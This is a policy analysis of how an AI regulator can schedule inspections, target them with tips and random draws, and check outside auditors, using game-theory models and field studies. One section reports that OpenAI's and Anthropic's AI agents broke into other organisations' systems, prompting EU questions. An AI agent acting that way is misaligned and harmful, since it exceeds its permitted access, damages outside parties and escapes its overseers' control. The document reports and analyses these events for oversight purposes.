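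*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) gives more direct evidence about predictable schedules. Under the US Clean Air Act, many air-quality monitors took a reading only once every six days, on dates that were public in advance. Using satellite data, which also covered the other days, Zou found that particle pollution was about 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The difference was most apparent when pollution was high and a city risked breaching the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to time the reductions.

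An average difference of 1.6 percent is small, perhaps because many polluters can't change their output for a single day. A developer could switch a software safeguard on for an audit and off again much more easily. Zou could detect the difference only because a second instrument was running all the time. An AI regulator with a published schedule would need a similar second source of evidence, such as logs that the developer can't edit or reports from customers.

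### What a developer can do between audits

Much of what an AI regulator sees is reports that developers write themselves. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* simulates a company that reports one figure in each of 12 rounds. Each round represents one six-month reporting cycle for large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, so the simulation covers six years.

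In each round, the company gives a figure between 0 and 1 and the size of the sample behind it. This could be the share of dangerous requests that a model refused. The auditor knows the true figure in the rounds it audits and objects if the difference is larger than the usual margin of error for a sample of that size. The simulated company can use one of five tactics:

- report the figure from two rounds earlier, so that bad news arrives late
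- add 0.05 to the true figure every time
- calculate the figure in five defensible ways and report the highest
- cut the sample from 1,000 to 100 when the true figure is below 0.4, and add 0.05
- report honestly in the rounds that the auditor will check, and add 0.05 in all others

The auditor can follow one of five policies. Under the first three, it audits one round, every third round, or four rounds drawn at random. Under the fourth, it audits every third round and rejects any sample below 500. Under the fifth, it starts with two scheduled audits and, once it sees a difference above 0.04, audits every later round. The company knows the dates of all scheduled audits, including those drawn at random.

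A company can escape detection by misreporting when nobody is checking, or by offering so little evidence that the auditor can't distinguish a false figure from chance error. Near a true value of 0.5, the margin of error is about 0.03 for a sample of 1,000 and about 0.10 for a sample of 100. An exaggeration of 0.05 is therefore visible in the larger sample but not in the smaller one, even if the auditor checks every round. The table shows how long three of the policies take to detect three of the tactics, counting from the start.

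| The company adds 0.05 | Audit every third round | Also require a sample of 500 | Audit more after a suspicious difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| in every round | 2 rounds | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
| and cuts the sample to 100 | never | 2 rounds | never |
| only in unaudited rounds | never | never | never |

Requiring a minimum sample solves the problem of thin evidence. A minimum of about 380 cases would have been just enough to expose an exaggeration of 0.05, but exposing one of 0.02 would take about 2,400. A small developer may not have that many cases to report, and the rule would then flag it even if it were honest.

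Auditing more often after a suspicious difference limits how long a known problem can continue. Against a company that always exaggerates, this policy leaves four rounds unaudited, compared with eight when the auditor checks every third round. The policy doesn't help when samples are small, because the auditor notices the difference and starts checking every round, but the difference falls within the margin of error each time. It also doesn't help against a company that is honest on the scheduled dates, because that company never arouses suspicion.

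A separate test covered the remaining case, a company that misreports only when it is safe to do so. The auditor kept its four random audit dates private, and the company either exaggerated in every round or guessed which rounds to report honestly. The auditor caught it in all 30 runs, after an average of 1.3 rounds when it always exaggerated and 2.1 when it guessed.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. In the simulation, the basic test flagged an honest company with ordinary sampling errors in about 5 percent of audited rounds. Over four audits, the chance of at least one false alarm was about 19 percent. A stricter test brought the risk for the whole series close to 5 percent but slowed detection. When the auditor checked every third round, catching a company that picked its best result took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7.

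This simulation of invented companies gives neither side any payoffs and computes no equilibrium, so it can't predict which tactic a profit-seeking developer would choose. The size of the exaggeration and of the samples were chosen so that the tactics would have an effect. The auditor also has perfect knowledge of the truth in audited rounds, which no AI regulator has. The results show which weaknesses an audit policy leaves open, but not how often companies exploit them.

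The test with private dates also leaves out the tactic illustrated by Dresher's game. A company that knows there will be four audits in 12 rounds can count them. The fourth comes in the tenth or eleventh round on average, and after that the company can report anything without being audited. Deciding at random in each round, independently of the others, whether to audit would remove this opportunity here too.

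### Proving that a secret schedule exists

A regulator should announce roughly how likely an inspection is but keep the dates private. However, as with any random schedule, the regulator could then skip inspections without anyone noticing.

The regulator can solve this by sealing the schedule in advance. At the start of the year, it draws the dates, saves them in a file, and publishes only the file's digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). At the end of the year, it publishes the file, and anyone can check that the fingerprint matches and that the inspections took place. The file should also contain a long random number. There are only 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12, so without that number, a developer could compute the fingerprint of every possible schedule and find the one that matches.

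The regulator would have to draw a separate result for each developer in each quarter before sealing the file. It should also say in advance when it may depart from the schedule, because an urgent incident could require an unplanned inspection. It can add inspections without harming the policy, but not skip scheduled ones.

### Why enforcement comes in waves

The first inspection of a new kind costs much more than those that follow, because the regulator has to hire specialists, learn the technology and build tools. We have ignored these start-up costs so far, but Dilmé and Garrett (2017) show in *Residual Deterrence* that such costs can produce waves of enforcement.

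Their model repeats the one-period inspection game with a new firm in each period. Firms can see past convictions but not whether the regulator is currently inspecting. A conviction proves that the regulator was inspecting at the time. Because restarting inspections would be expensive, the regulator has a reason to continue, so the next firms infer that it is probably still inspecting, and fewer of them offend. This fall in offending, which outlasts the crackdown, is called residual deterrence.

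If no further convictions follow, firms slowly come to doubt that the regulator is still inspecting. Suppose they think there is an 80 percent chance that it is, and 5 percent of firms would offend. A period without a conviction lowers their estimate only to about 79 percent, because there were few offenders to catch. Eventually the estimate falls far enough that offending returns to its usual level. The regulator then becomes willing to pay the start-up cost again, and the next conviction begins another cycle.

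Start-up costs increase the usual level of offending. If S is the cost of starting and δ is the value today of a euro next year, the formula is

v = (k + (1 − δ)S) / (H − δS),

where k is the yearly cost of inspecting and H is the value of a detection, as in the one-period game. With k = €1 million, H = €20 million and δ = 0.9, 5 percent of firms offend if there is no start-up cost. At a start-up cost of €5 million, the figure is 9.7 percent, and at €10 million it is 18 percent.

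Higher start-up costs also make the quiet period after a conviction longer, so a long quiet period isn't necessarily a sign of a good regulator. Dilmé and Garrett prove that if the regulator can change course often enough, lower start-up costs reduce average offending over the long run. They suggest lowering these costs through broad mandates, flexible hiring and a permanent research team. The secure test environments that the AI Office is building could also lower its start-up costs, if it keeps them staffed between investigations.

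Several studies that Dilmé and Garrett cite fit this pattern. American bread makers cut their mark-ups after the government prosecuted others for fixing prices, and paper mills committed fewer water-pollution violations after nearby mills were fined. During a six-month police crackdown in Georgetown, Washington, arrests and fines rose sharply, while robberies fell modestly. Residents still believed the risk of getting caught was high at least a month after the crackdown ended.

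However, people may simply overreact to recent news. Dilmé and Garrett discuss a study of British soldiers in the First World War, who deserted slightly less after an execution for desertion even though the risk to later deserters hadn't increased. Conviction records could help to distinguish the two explanations. If a conviction changes only people's beliefs, they should commit fewer offences, so convictions should fall. If the regulator really is more active, convictions may rise, as arrests did in Georgetown.

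The model's results also depend on what the regulator wants. In the main version it wants convictions, but Dilmé and Garrett also consider a regulator that cares only about preventing offences. The same waves can then occur, but it is also possible that the regulator never inspects, because firms wouldn't react to a conviction and so it has no reason to seek one. An AI regulator can make the better outcome, the one with waves, more likely by publicising what it finds. It should be slower to announce that an investigation has ended, because developers may stay careful for longer if they don't know.

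### Evaluators who stay

A regulator could avoid choosing inspection dates by keeping someone inside the developer all year. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Hungary has proposed that the EU place its own teams inside developers.

Two evaluators at each of twelve developers, working 44 weeks a year, would take 1,056 person-weeks, more than the 836 that the AI Office's safety unit is estimated to have for all its inspections. Two at each of the three leading developers would take 264 person-weeks, about a third of the unit's capacity.

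A resident evaluator may not find more violations than surprise visits would. Suppose a developer has ten areas to check, each check takes one person-week, and a violation lasts eight weeks and leaves no evidence afterward. One resident evaluator who works 44 weeks a year and checks a random area each week has about a 51 percent chance of checking the right area during the violation. Four surprise visits a year, each by ten inspectors for one week, take 40 person-weeks and have about a 49 percent chance. The chances are close because both arrangements use about the same amount of inspection work.

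A resident inspector who knows the company's systems can notice when a log has gaps or a test has quietly changed, which a visiting inspector might miss. Having a resident also removes most of the setup work for an investigation, and the developer has no arrival to prepare for. The resident should still choose what to examine each week at random and keep that choice private.

The same familiarity can lead to capture, where an inspector adopts the company's point of view. Resident inspectors depend on the company's staff for help and explanations, and may hesitate to report people they work with every day. They may also hope for a job at the company. Replacing the inspectors regularly limits this, but each new one has to learn the company's systems.

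In an invented example of this trade-off, a new evaluator finds 40 percent of violations in the first six months and 70 percent after that. As the evaluator loses independence, the share of its findings that it reports falls from 100 percent in the first year to 90 percent in the second and 70 percent in the third. Overall, 55 percent of violations are reported if evaluators are replaced every year, 59 percent if every two years, and about 56 percent if every three. The best interval depends on how fast evaluators learn and how fast they lose their independence, and nobody has measured either at an AI developer.

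A regulator could also send surprise inspectors who have never worked with the resident inspector. They would check the developer and, indirectly, the resident. If they found a serious violation in a week, the regulator would have reason to ask why the resident hadn't reported it.

The pledges and the Hungarian idea differ in who controls access. A developer that voluntarily invites evaluators can limit what they see or end the arrangement, and it might be most tempted to do so when they are about to find a problem. The evaluators may also tell the regulator nothing unless their contract or the law requires it. An EU team with legal powers wouldn't have these problems, but its members would have to come from the same small group of specialists who carry out the AI Office's other inspections.

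## Using tips, incident reports and past results to pick targets

A regulator can use the results of earlier inspections, along with information from employees, customers, outside experts and the developers themselves, to decide where to inspect next. But it will have much more of this evidence about some developers than others. If it relies on this evidence alone, it will miss violations at developers it has no evidence about.

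### What each signal leaves out

The AI Office has opened a secure inbox where people who work with developers, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff, can report violations and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. They may know things that no document contains, such as a test that managers cancelled. The number of reports depends partly on how many people work at a developer and how safe they feel, so a lack of reports could mean that the developer complies or that its staff are afraid.

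Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if they suspect the model's developer of breaching Articles 53 to 55. They have to identify themselves and give reasons for the complaint. These customers notice missing documentation and odd behaviour after release, but they rarely see how the developer tested the model. Because they depend on the model, they may hesitate to sign a complaint, or may file one as leverage in a price dispute. The Office's general complaints tool excludes Articles 53 to 55, so the public can't use it to report these breaches.

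Developers must also report serious incidents themselves and, according to Rhein-Zeitung, must do so immediately. A high number of reports can mean that a developer is good at noticing incidents. Suppose one developer has 20 incidents and notices 80 percent of them, while another has 40 and notices 25 percent. If each reports every incident it notices, the first will report 16 and the second 10. A regulator that ranked them by number of reports would inspect the first developer first, even though it is safer and more attentive.

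Watchdog groups such as the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaching California's law, must rely largely on what developers publish. A developer that publishes a long, candid safety report therefore gives its critics more material than one that publishes a single page.

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the AI Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to look into the matter, and its *Recital 163* gives investigations as an example of what could follow.

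At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, according to Springlex (2025), a site that reproduces EU law. The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs at least 31 votes. The European Commission says that most members work in academia, so few can observe what happens inside a developer. Alerts are therefore likely to be well argued but slow. They also concern risk, which a model can pose even if its developer has kept every commitment.

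A signal should change the regulator's plans more when violators produce it much more often than compliant developers do. The next table assumes the 10 percent violation rate from the earlier inspection game. The numbers in the second and third columns are invented, and the last two columns follow from them by Bayes' rule.

| Signal in a given year | Chance if the developer violates | Chance if it complies | Chance of a violation after the signal | Chance of a violation without it |
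|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower report | 20% | 1% | 69% | 8% |
| Watchdog allegation | 15% | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| Complaint from a company using the model | 10% | 5% | 18% | 9.5% |
| Incident report | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |

A whistleblower's report is strong evidence of a violation here, but its absence lowers the chance of one only from 10 to 8 percent. None of these signals gives the regulator much reason to stop checking a developer it has heard nothing about.

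Tips also deter violations directly. Let w be the chance that a tip alone exposes a violation. The developer's total chance of getting caught is w + (1 − w)qd. In the example with a gain of €200 million and a loss on detection of €1 billion, this total has to reach 20 percent to deter a violation. With d at 0.5, the regulator needs an inspection probability of 40 percent without tips, but only about 22 percent if tips expose one violation in ten.

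### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The clearest case of a signal leading to an inquiry in 2026 began that summer, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies told the European Commission before the incidents became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

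The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions on 6 November because, according to Henna Virkkunen, it had received incident reports but had no overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). In Diário de Notícias' account of the same interview, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, she said that companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their own agents were doing, and that other developers had also had incidents.

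The scientific panel had held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October. Its members then contributed questions to the Commission's requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. That account mentions no qualified alert, so the panel may have shaped the inquiry without a formal vote.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

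Bloomberg dates the questions to October, which doesn't match Virkkunen's statement, so there may have been an earlier round. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report of 14 October, says that the Office sent requests after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggest that treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment could get around the Act's exemption for research.

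Other developers may conclude from this that telling the regulator is dangerous. Suppose a developer discovers an incident nobody else knows about. If there is a 30 percent chance it will come out anyway, and concealment would then cost €500 million, hiding it costs €150 million on average. The developer will report the incident only if it expects the questions, headlines and proceedings that follow from reporting to cost less than that.

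The regulator can protect this source by treating a late or missing report much more harshly than the incident itself. It can also use other evidence to check whether developers with few reports really have few incidents. In this case, journalists supplied some of that evidence.

### Moving developers that break the rules to a watched group

A regulator can also use its own findings to decide where to inspect next. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why many American firms obeyed pollution rules even though agencies rarely inspected them or imposed heavy fines. In his model, a firm found in violation moves from an ordinary group to a closely watched one, and has to pass inspection to return.

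Suppose twelve developers each save €10 million a year by breaking a provision, and the fine is €8 million. The regulator can make an average of 3.6 inspections a year, and an inspection always finds the violation. If the regulator spreads its inspections evenly, each developer faces a 30 percent chance of inspection each year, and nobody complies. Even certain inspection wouldn't be enough, because the fine is smaller than the gain.

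Now suppose the regulator inspects developers in the ordinary group with probability 0.2 and those in the watched group with probability 0.6. The first time an inspector finds a violation, the regulator moves the developer to the watched group without fining it. If an inspector finds a violation there, the developer pays the €8 million fine. After a clean inspection, it returns to the ordinary group the next year.

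A watched developer that keeps violating gains €10 million and pays an average of €4.8 million in fines, so it is €5.2 million ahead. If it complies, it has a 60 percent chance of returning to the ordinary group, where it can violate at little risk. With a euro next year worth 90 cents today, the value of being in the ordinary group instead of the watched one is

10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ €12.2 million.

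The 0.2 in this formula is one minus the sum of the yearly chances of leaving each group, 0.2 and 0.6. Complying is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 12.2, or €6.6 million, more than the €5.2 million from violating.

On average, three developers are in the watched group and comply, while the other nine are in the ordinary group and violate. Compliance has risen from zero to 25 percent with the same budget of 3.6 inspections a year, and with a fine that could never deter a violation by itself.

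The remaining 75 percent is a serious drawback when one violation could do great harm. In this example, a developer breaks the rule for an average of five years before an inspector finds out, then complies for about 20 months. Most things about a frontier developer change within five years, and revisions to its commitments can make an old finding irrelevant.

The regulator could get all twelve developers to comply if being watched cost a developer another €36 million a year, for instance because extra checks slowed its releases. Developers in the ordinary group would comply to avoid that cost, so the watched group would be empty and 2.4 inspections a year would be enough. But a mistaken finding would also become very expensive for an innocent developer, which would then have a strong reason to contest it.

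The Commission's additional questions put OpenAI and Anthropic in something like a watched group, though the companies' own disclosures helped put them there. In Harrington's model, firms in such a group have an incentive to comply because they know how to leave it, but the Commission hasn't publicly said what OpenAI and Anthropic would have to do to leave.

### Why suspicion alone teaches too little

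A regulator that inspects only developers it already suspects never learns whether it should have suspected the others. Its records will seem to justify its choices, because all its findings come from the developers it chose to inspect.

New York City's search for illegally divided dwellings is a well-known success of data-guided inspection. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) reports that inspectors had found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13 percent of cases, and that the share rose above 70 percent after the city combined its databases to predict which buildings were dangerous. An earlier version of that paper, *Predictive Enforcement* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2023), adds that the team was choosing among 25,000 complaints a year. The higher rate doesn't show how many dangerous buildings nobody complained about.

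The 2023 version also cites a simulation by Lum and Isaac, who applied a commercial crime-prediction program to past drug arrests in Oakland. The program would have sent patrols mostly to two areas, although health surveys suggested that drug use was much more widespread.

The 2026 model explains why even an inspector that draws correct conclusions from its data can gain nothing from them. Conditions at a site switch at random between risky and safe, and the inspector can't observe them directly. Violations can occur only under risky conditions, so finding one proves that the site is risky. If the inspector finds nothing, its estimate p that the site is risky changes at the rate

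ρL(1 − p) − ρHp − p(1 − p)λxy.

Here ρL and ρH are the rates at which safe sites become risky and risky ones become safe. Opportunities to violate arise at rate λ in a risky site, x is the share of them that people take, and y is how intensively the inspector watches, from 0 to 1. The last term is the reassurance from watching and finding nothing. If y is 0, that term is zero and the estimate drifts back to its long-run average.

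In one of the paper's illustrations, both switching rates are 1, so a site is risky half the time. A risky site offers four opportunities a year for a violation. The inspector loses 1 for each undetected violation and 1.5 a year for full monitoring. If people take every opportunity, an inspector that considers only the present will monitor when 4p is more than 1.5, where p is the probability that the site is risky. This happens when p is above 37.5 percent.

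After a while without findings, the inspector's estimate p falls to 37.5 percent, where monitoring costs exactly as much as it saves. If the inspector stopped watching, p would rise again, so it ends up watching about 27 percent of the time, which keeps p steady. It never becomes confident enough to save money by stopping, because that would require more watching. Its average loss is 1.5 a year, the same as if it had ignored its data and watched constantly.

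An inspector that also values what it will learn keeps watching at lower levels of suspicion. In the version of the model where potential violators choose whether to violate, they comply if they expect the inspector to be watching more than 30 percent of the time. The table shows the solution to Che and colleagues' equations for the same example.

| How the inspector uses its data | Share of opportunities that people take |
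|---|---|
| Ignores it | 75% |
| Watches only when current suspicion justifies it | 82% |
| Also watches in order to learn | about 67% |

Under the second approach, people violate more often than if the inspector ignored its data, but the inspector's overall loss is the same. The third approach reduces that loss by at least a tenth.

This also partly solves the problem of maintaining an inspection policy once it succeeds. A regulator that needs up-to-date information has its own reason to keep inspecting, even without a commitment to do so. Higher penalties also reduce violations in this case, whereas in the ordinary inspection game the regulator would respond to them by inspecting less.

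Tips can help an inspector that doesn't plan for learning, because they provide information about places where it isn't looking. But in the illustration where people take every opportunity to commit a violation, tips would have to expose more than about 27 percent of violations for the inspector to do better than it would by ignoring its data. Below that level, the absence of a tip isn't strong enough evidence of compliance.

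The benefit of learning disappears if potential violators see the same data as the inspector, because they then know exactly when suspicion is low and adjust their behaviour. In the model, each person acts only once and can't see past findings. But a frontier developer remembers every visit and knows what it reported, so it can estimate how suspicious the regulator is. The regulator can still publish its findings to deter others, but it should keep its current ranking of suspects secret.

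### Reserving some inspections for random choice

The simplest remedy is to set aside a fixed share of inspections and choose their targets at random, including from developers and provisions that nobody suspects. The US Internal Revenue Service has long audited a random sample of tax returns, in addition to suspicious ones, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid.

In 2023 Peter Henderson and co-authors, working with the agency, published a method for pursuing both aims in one programme. It groups returns by predicted underpayment and draws at random within each group, taking more from the riskier groups. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the agency can correct for auditing some groups more heavily. On the agency's data, the method found about as much unpaid tax as the alternatives and also gave an unbiased estimate for the whole population.

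The same approach would work with the 480 provisions assumed earlier for twelve developers. Say the regulator suspects violations of 80 of them. It checks 30 of these and finds 15 violations. It also checks 10 of the other 400, chosen at random, and finds one. The best estimate is 40 violations among the suspected provisions and 40 among the rest. If it had used all 40 checks on suspected provisions, it would have found about four more violations but learned nothing about the other 400 provisions, which contain an estimated half of all violations.

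A regulator learns little from ten random checks, though. If one of the ten finds a violation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the total runs from 1 to 178 violations among the 400 provisions. If 40 random checks found four violations, the interval would run from 11 to 95. A regulator with a small budget may need to pool several years of results, which works only if the provisions stay similar enough to compare.

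The share of inspections assigned at random can still favor some sites over others. Che and colleagues suggest giving each site a priority equal to the highest inspection cost at which it would still be worth checking. A site that recently seemed safe gradually rises in priority while it goes unchecked, and a clean inspection usually lowers its priority again. This should use inspectors' time better than a uniform draw, but it is only close to optimal, and the theory behind it is strongest when there are many sites. For a dozen developers, a simpler rule might work nearly as well, such as doubling a provision's chance of selection after two years without a check.

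### What inspections achieved elsewhere

Field studies of older regulators give some idea of what better targeting can achieve. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for inspection. After inspection, the inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs, with no detectable loss of jobs.

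In 2023 the same three researchers studied a programme in which OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, concentrated on dangerous workplaces but chose some of its targets at random. Inspections reduced serious injuries by an average of 9 percent over the next five years. The researchers then used machine learning to estimate the effect of choosing targets in other ways. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections were likely to prevent the most. Inspecting those where the most injuries were likely to occur would have done nearly as well.

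That last finding is encouraging for regulators with limited data, because predicting where harm will occur is easier than predicting where an inspection will reduce it. But it won't hold everywhere. In the earlier example, the developer with the greatest harm had a deterrence threshold above 1, so inspections couldn't change its behavior.

In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of factories. They required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. In results published in 2018, these factories complied only slightly more often than the others. On its face, this is evidence against random inspection.

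The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own choices did. When it chose which factories to visit, the regulator inspected half of them less than once a year and might inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Officials evidently had some useful information about which factories to visit, although the researchers judged that information poor and thought better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

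If a chosen inspection achieves three times as much as a random one, picking a fifth of all inspections at random reduces the immediate benefit by about 13 percent. The regulator makes up that loss if what it learns from the random inspections makes its chosen ones 17 percent more effective. The OSHA study suggests that there was room for a much larger improvement, which the researchers could measure because some of the inspections had been random.

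### What changes with a dozen developers

Those regulators oversaw many broadly comparable sites and dealt with countable harms, such as injuries and smoke. AI regulators have only about a dozen frontier developers to inspect, and the harms they most want to prevent are rare. If each developer had a 5 percent chance of a severe incident each year, and inspection halved that chance, a controlled experiment would need about 900 developer-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. With twelve developers split evenly between the two groups, that would take about 150 years.

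The regulator can get results sooner by measuring more common failures, such as missed tests, late reviews of alerts, or minor escapes from test environments. It then has to assume that developers with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a catastrophe. This is plausible when both have the same cause, such as poor monitoring, but a developer could also improve its paperwork without making its models safer.

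Treating each of the 480 provisions as a separate case also helps less than it seems to. The same managers and safety team are responsible for many of a developer's provisions, so a careless developer is likely to break several. If results within a developer have a correlation of 0.2, the 480 provisions provide about as much information as 55 unrelated ones. Lessons from one company also may not apply to another. For example, a finding about how well a developer monitors use of the models it sells access to on its own servers is of little use in assessing a developer that releases its weights and can't see how people use them.

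For these reasons, I expect the AI Office to gain less from statistical prediction than OSHA could have, and more from reading individual cases closely. Even without thousands of sites, there is still a strong argument for checking provisions where the regulator doesn't suspect a violation, because conditions change where it isn't looking. They change faster at AI developers than at most factories.

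A fifth of the safety unit's estimated 836 person-weeks would cover about 26 random checks at the average time per check assumed earlier, or roughly two per developer. Each provision would have about a 5 percent chance of being checked this way each year. That would deter few violations, so the Office would have to justify these checks mainly by what it learned from them.

The law also limits what the Office could choose by lot. A random draw could decide which developers must document their compliance with a particular provision. But under Article 92 the Office can test a model only if the documents were insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. A developer with sufficient documents and no known incidents might therefore never have its model tested, even if the draw picked it every year.

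## Using outside auditors and checking their work

A yearly audit by an outside firm could cover developers whose models the AI Office has no legal ground to test, and the developers would pay for it. The safety unit has time to fully inspect only about three developers a year. If private auditors did full inspections of all twelve, the unit could re-check a sample of their reports instead.

But auditors may skip work to save money, or overlook a violation to keep a client. The regulator therefore has to decide which auditors and audit reports to re-check, as well as which developers to inspect.

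### What the new audit rules require

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, SB 315, requires audits of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

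Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit covers only the section of the Act that requires a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model. The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them. Skadden describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations in general.

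The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary to do this, but it can require the auditor to read documents on site and forbid copying or note-taking. An auditor under those restrictions would leave few working papers for anyone to re-check.

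Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it, so they may learn no more than the public does. A developer that fails to arrange an audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The Act sets no penalty for careless auditors and does not provide for the state to repeat any of their work.

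Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted in July that neither California nor New York required independent audits. California has since enacted two bills on auditing. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, which gives the state a list of firms to watch but doesn't change who chooses the auditor, who pays or who reads the report. SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers would have chosen their own certifier.

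In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company that chose a lenient auditor, narrowed the audit or kept the report to itself would face no legal penalty under it.

### An audit system that failed, and a repair

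Gujarat, the site of the earlier inspection experiment, has required yearly private audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. As in Illinois, the audited company chose and paid the auditor. The rules included safeguards, such as barring auditors from working for the same client for more than three years in a row and revoking their certification for a false report. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

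Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Of 473 factories, they placed about half in the new system at random and left the rest in the old one for comparison. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
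- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements. These visits, called back-checks, were unannounced and typically came about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

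Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories in the old system and found that the ordinary audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that 93 percent of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

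Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported compliance less often at the factories in the new one, so better auditors joining the new system probably don't explain the result.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest factories accounted for the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest auditing raises the chance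 of detection (d), but a factory has little reason to change its behaviour if the loss on detection (F) is small.

The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few very dirty factories influenced the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per factory and the costs at $1,300.

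The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect. The changes also support one another. If auditors only received higher pay, they could take the money without reporting more accurately. Back-checks alone would still leave them with a reason to please clients who might rehire them.

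Illinois has adopted few of these changes:

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory, at a negotiated price | A common pool, at a fixed rate | The developer, but not according to the result |
| Who re-checks the work | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Independent engineering colleges | Nobody under the Act |
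| What an inaccurate auditor could lose | Its certification, on paper | Its certification and, in the second year, some of its pay | No penalty under the Act |

Illinois could fund back-checks without using general taxes. The Act makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it, and the legislature could add back-checks to those costs. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complex industries, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's systems. That would suit AI developers, though it would also give auditor and developer more time to become friendly.

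### How many back-checks keep an auditor honest

The formula for the deterrence threshold also applies when the auditor is the one being inspected. The gain is what the auditor earns from a false report, and the loss is what it forfeits if a back-check exposes the falsehood.

Suppose an auditor saves €0.5 million by doing a superficial audit, and a favourable report also protects €1 million of future profit from the same client. A back-check has an 80 percent chance of exposing a false report. If the state then strikes the auditor off its registry, the auditor loses €5 million in future profit. The lowest back-check probability that keeps the auditor honest is 1.5 / (0.8 × 5), or 37.5 percent. If the regulator assigns auditors by lot and pays them from a common pool, the auditor no longer gains by pleasing the client, and the threshold falls to 12.5 percent. The next table adds a case in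 which the auditor loses only a €1 million fee.

| Back-check probability needed | Auditor is struck off | Auditor loses only its fee |
|---|---|---|
| Developer picks and pays | 37.5% | No probability is high enough |
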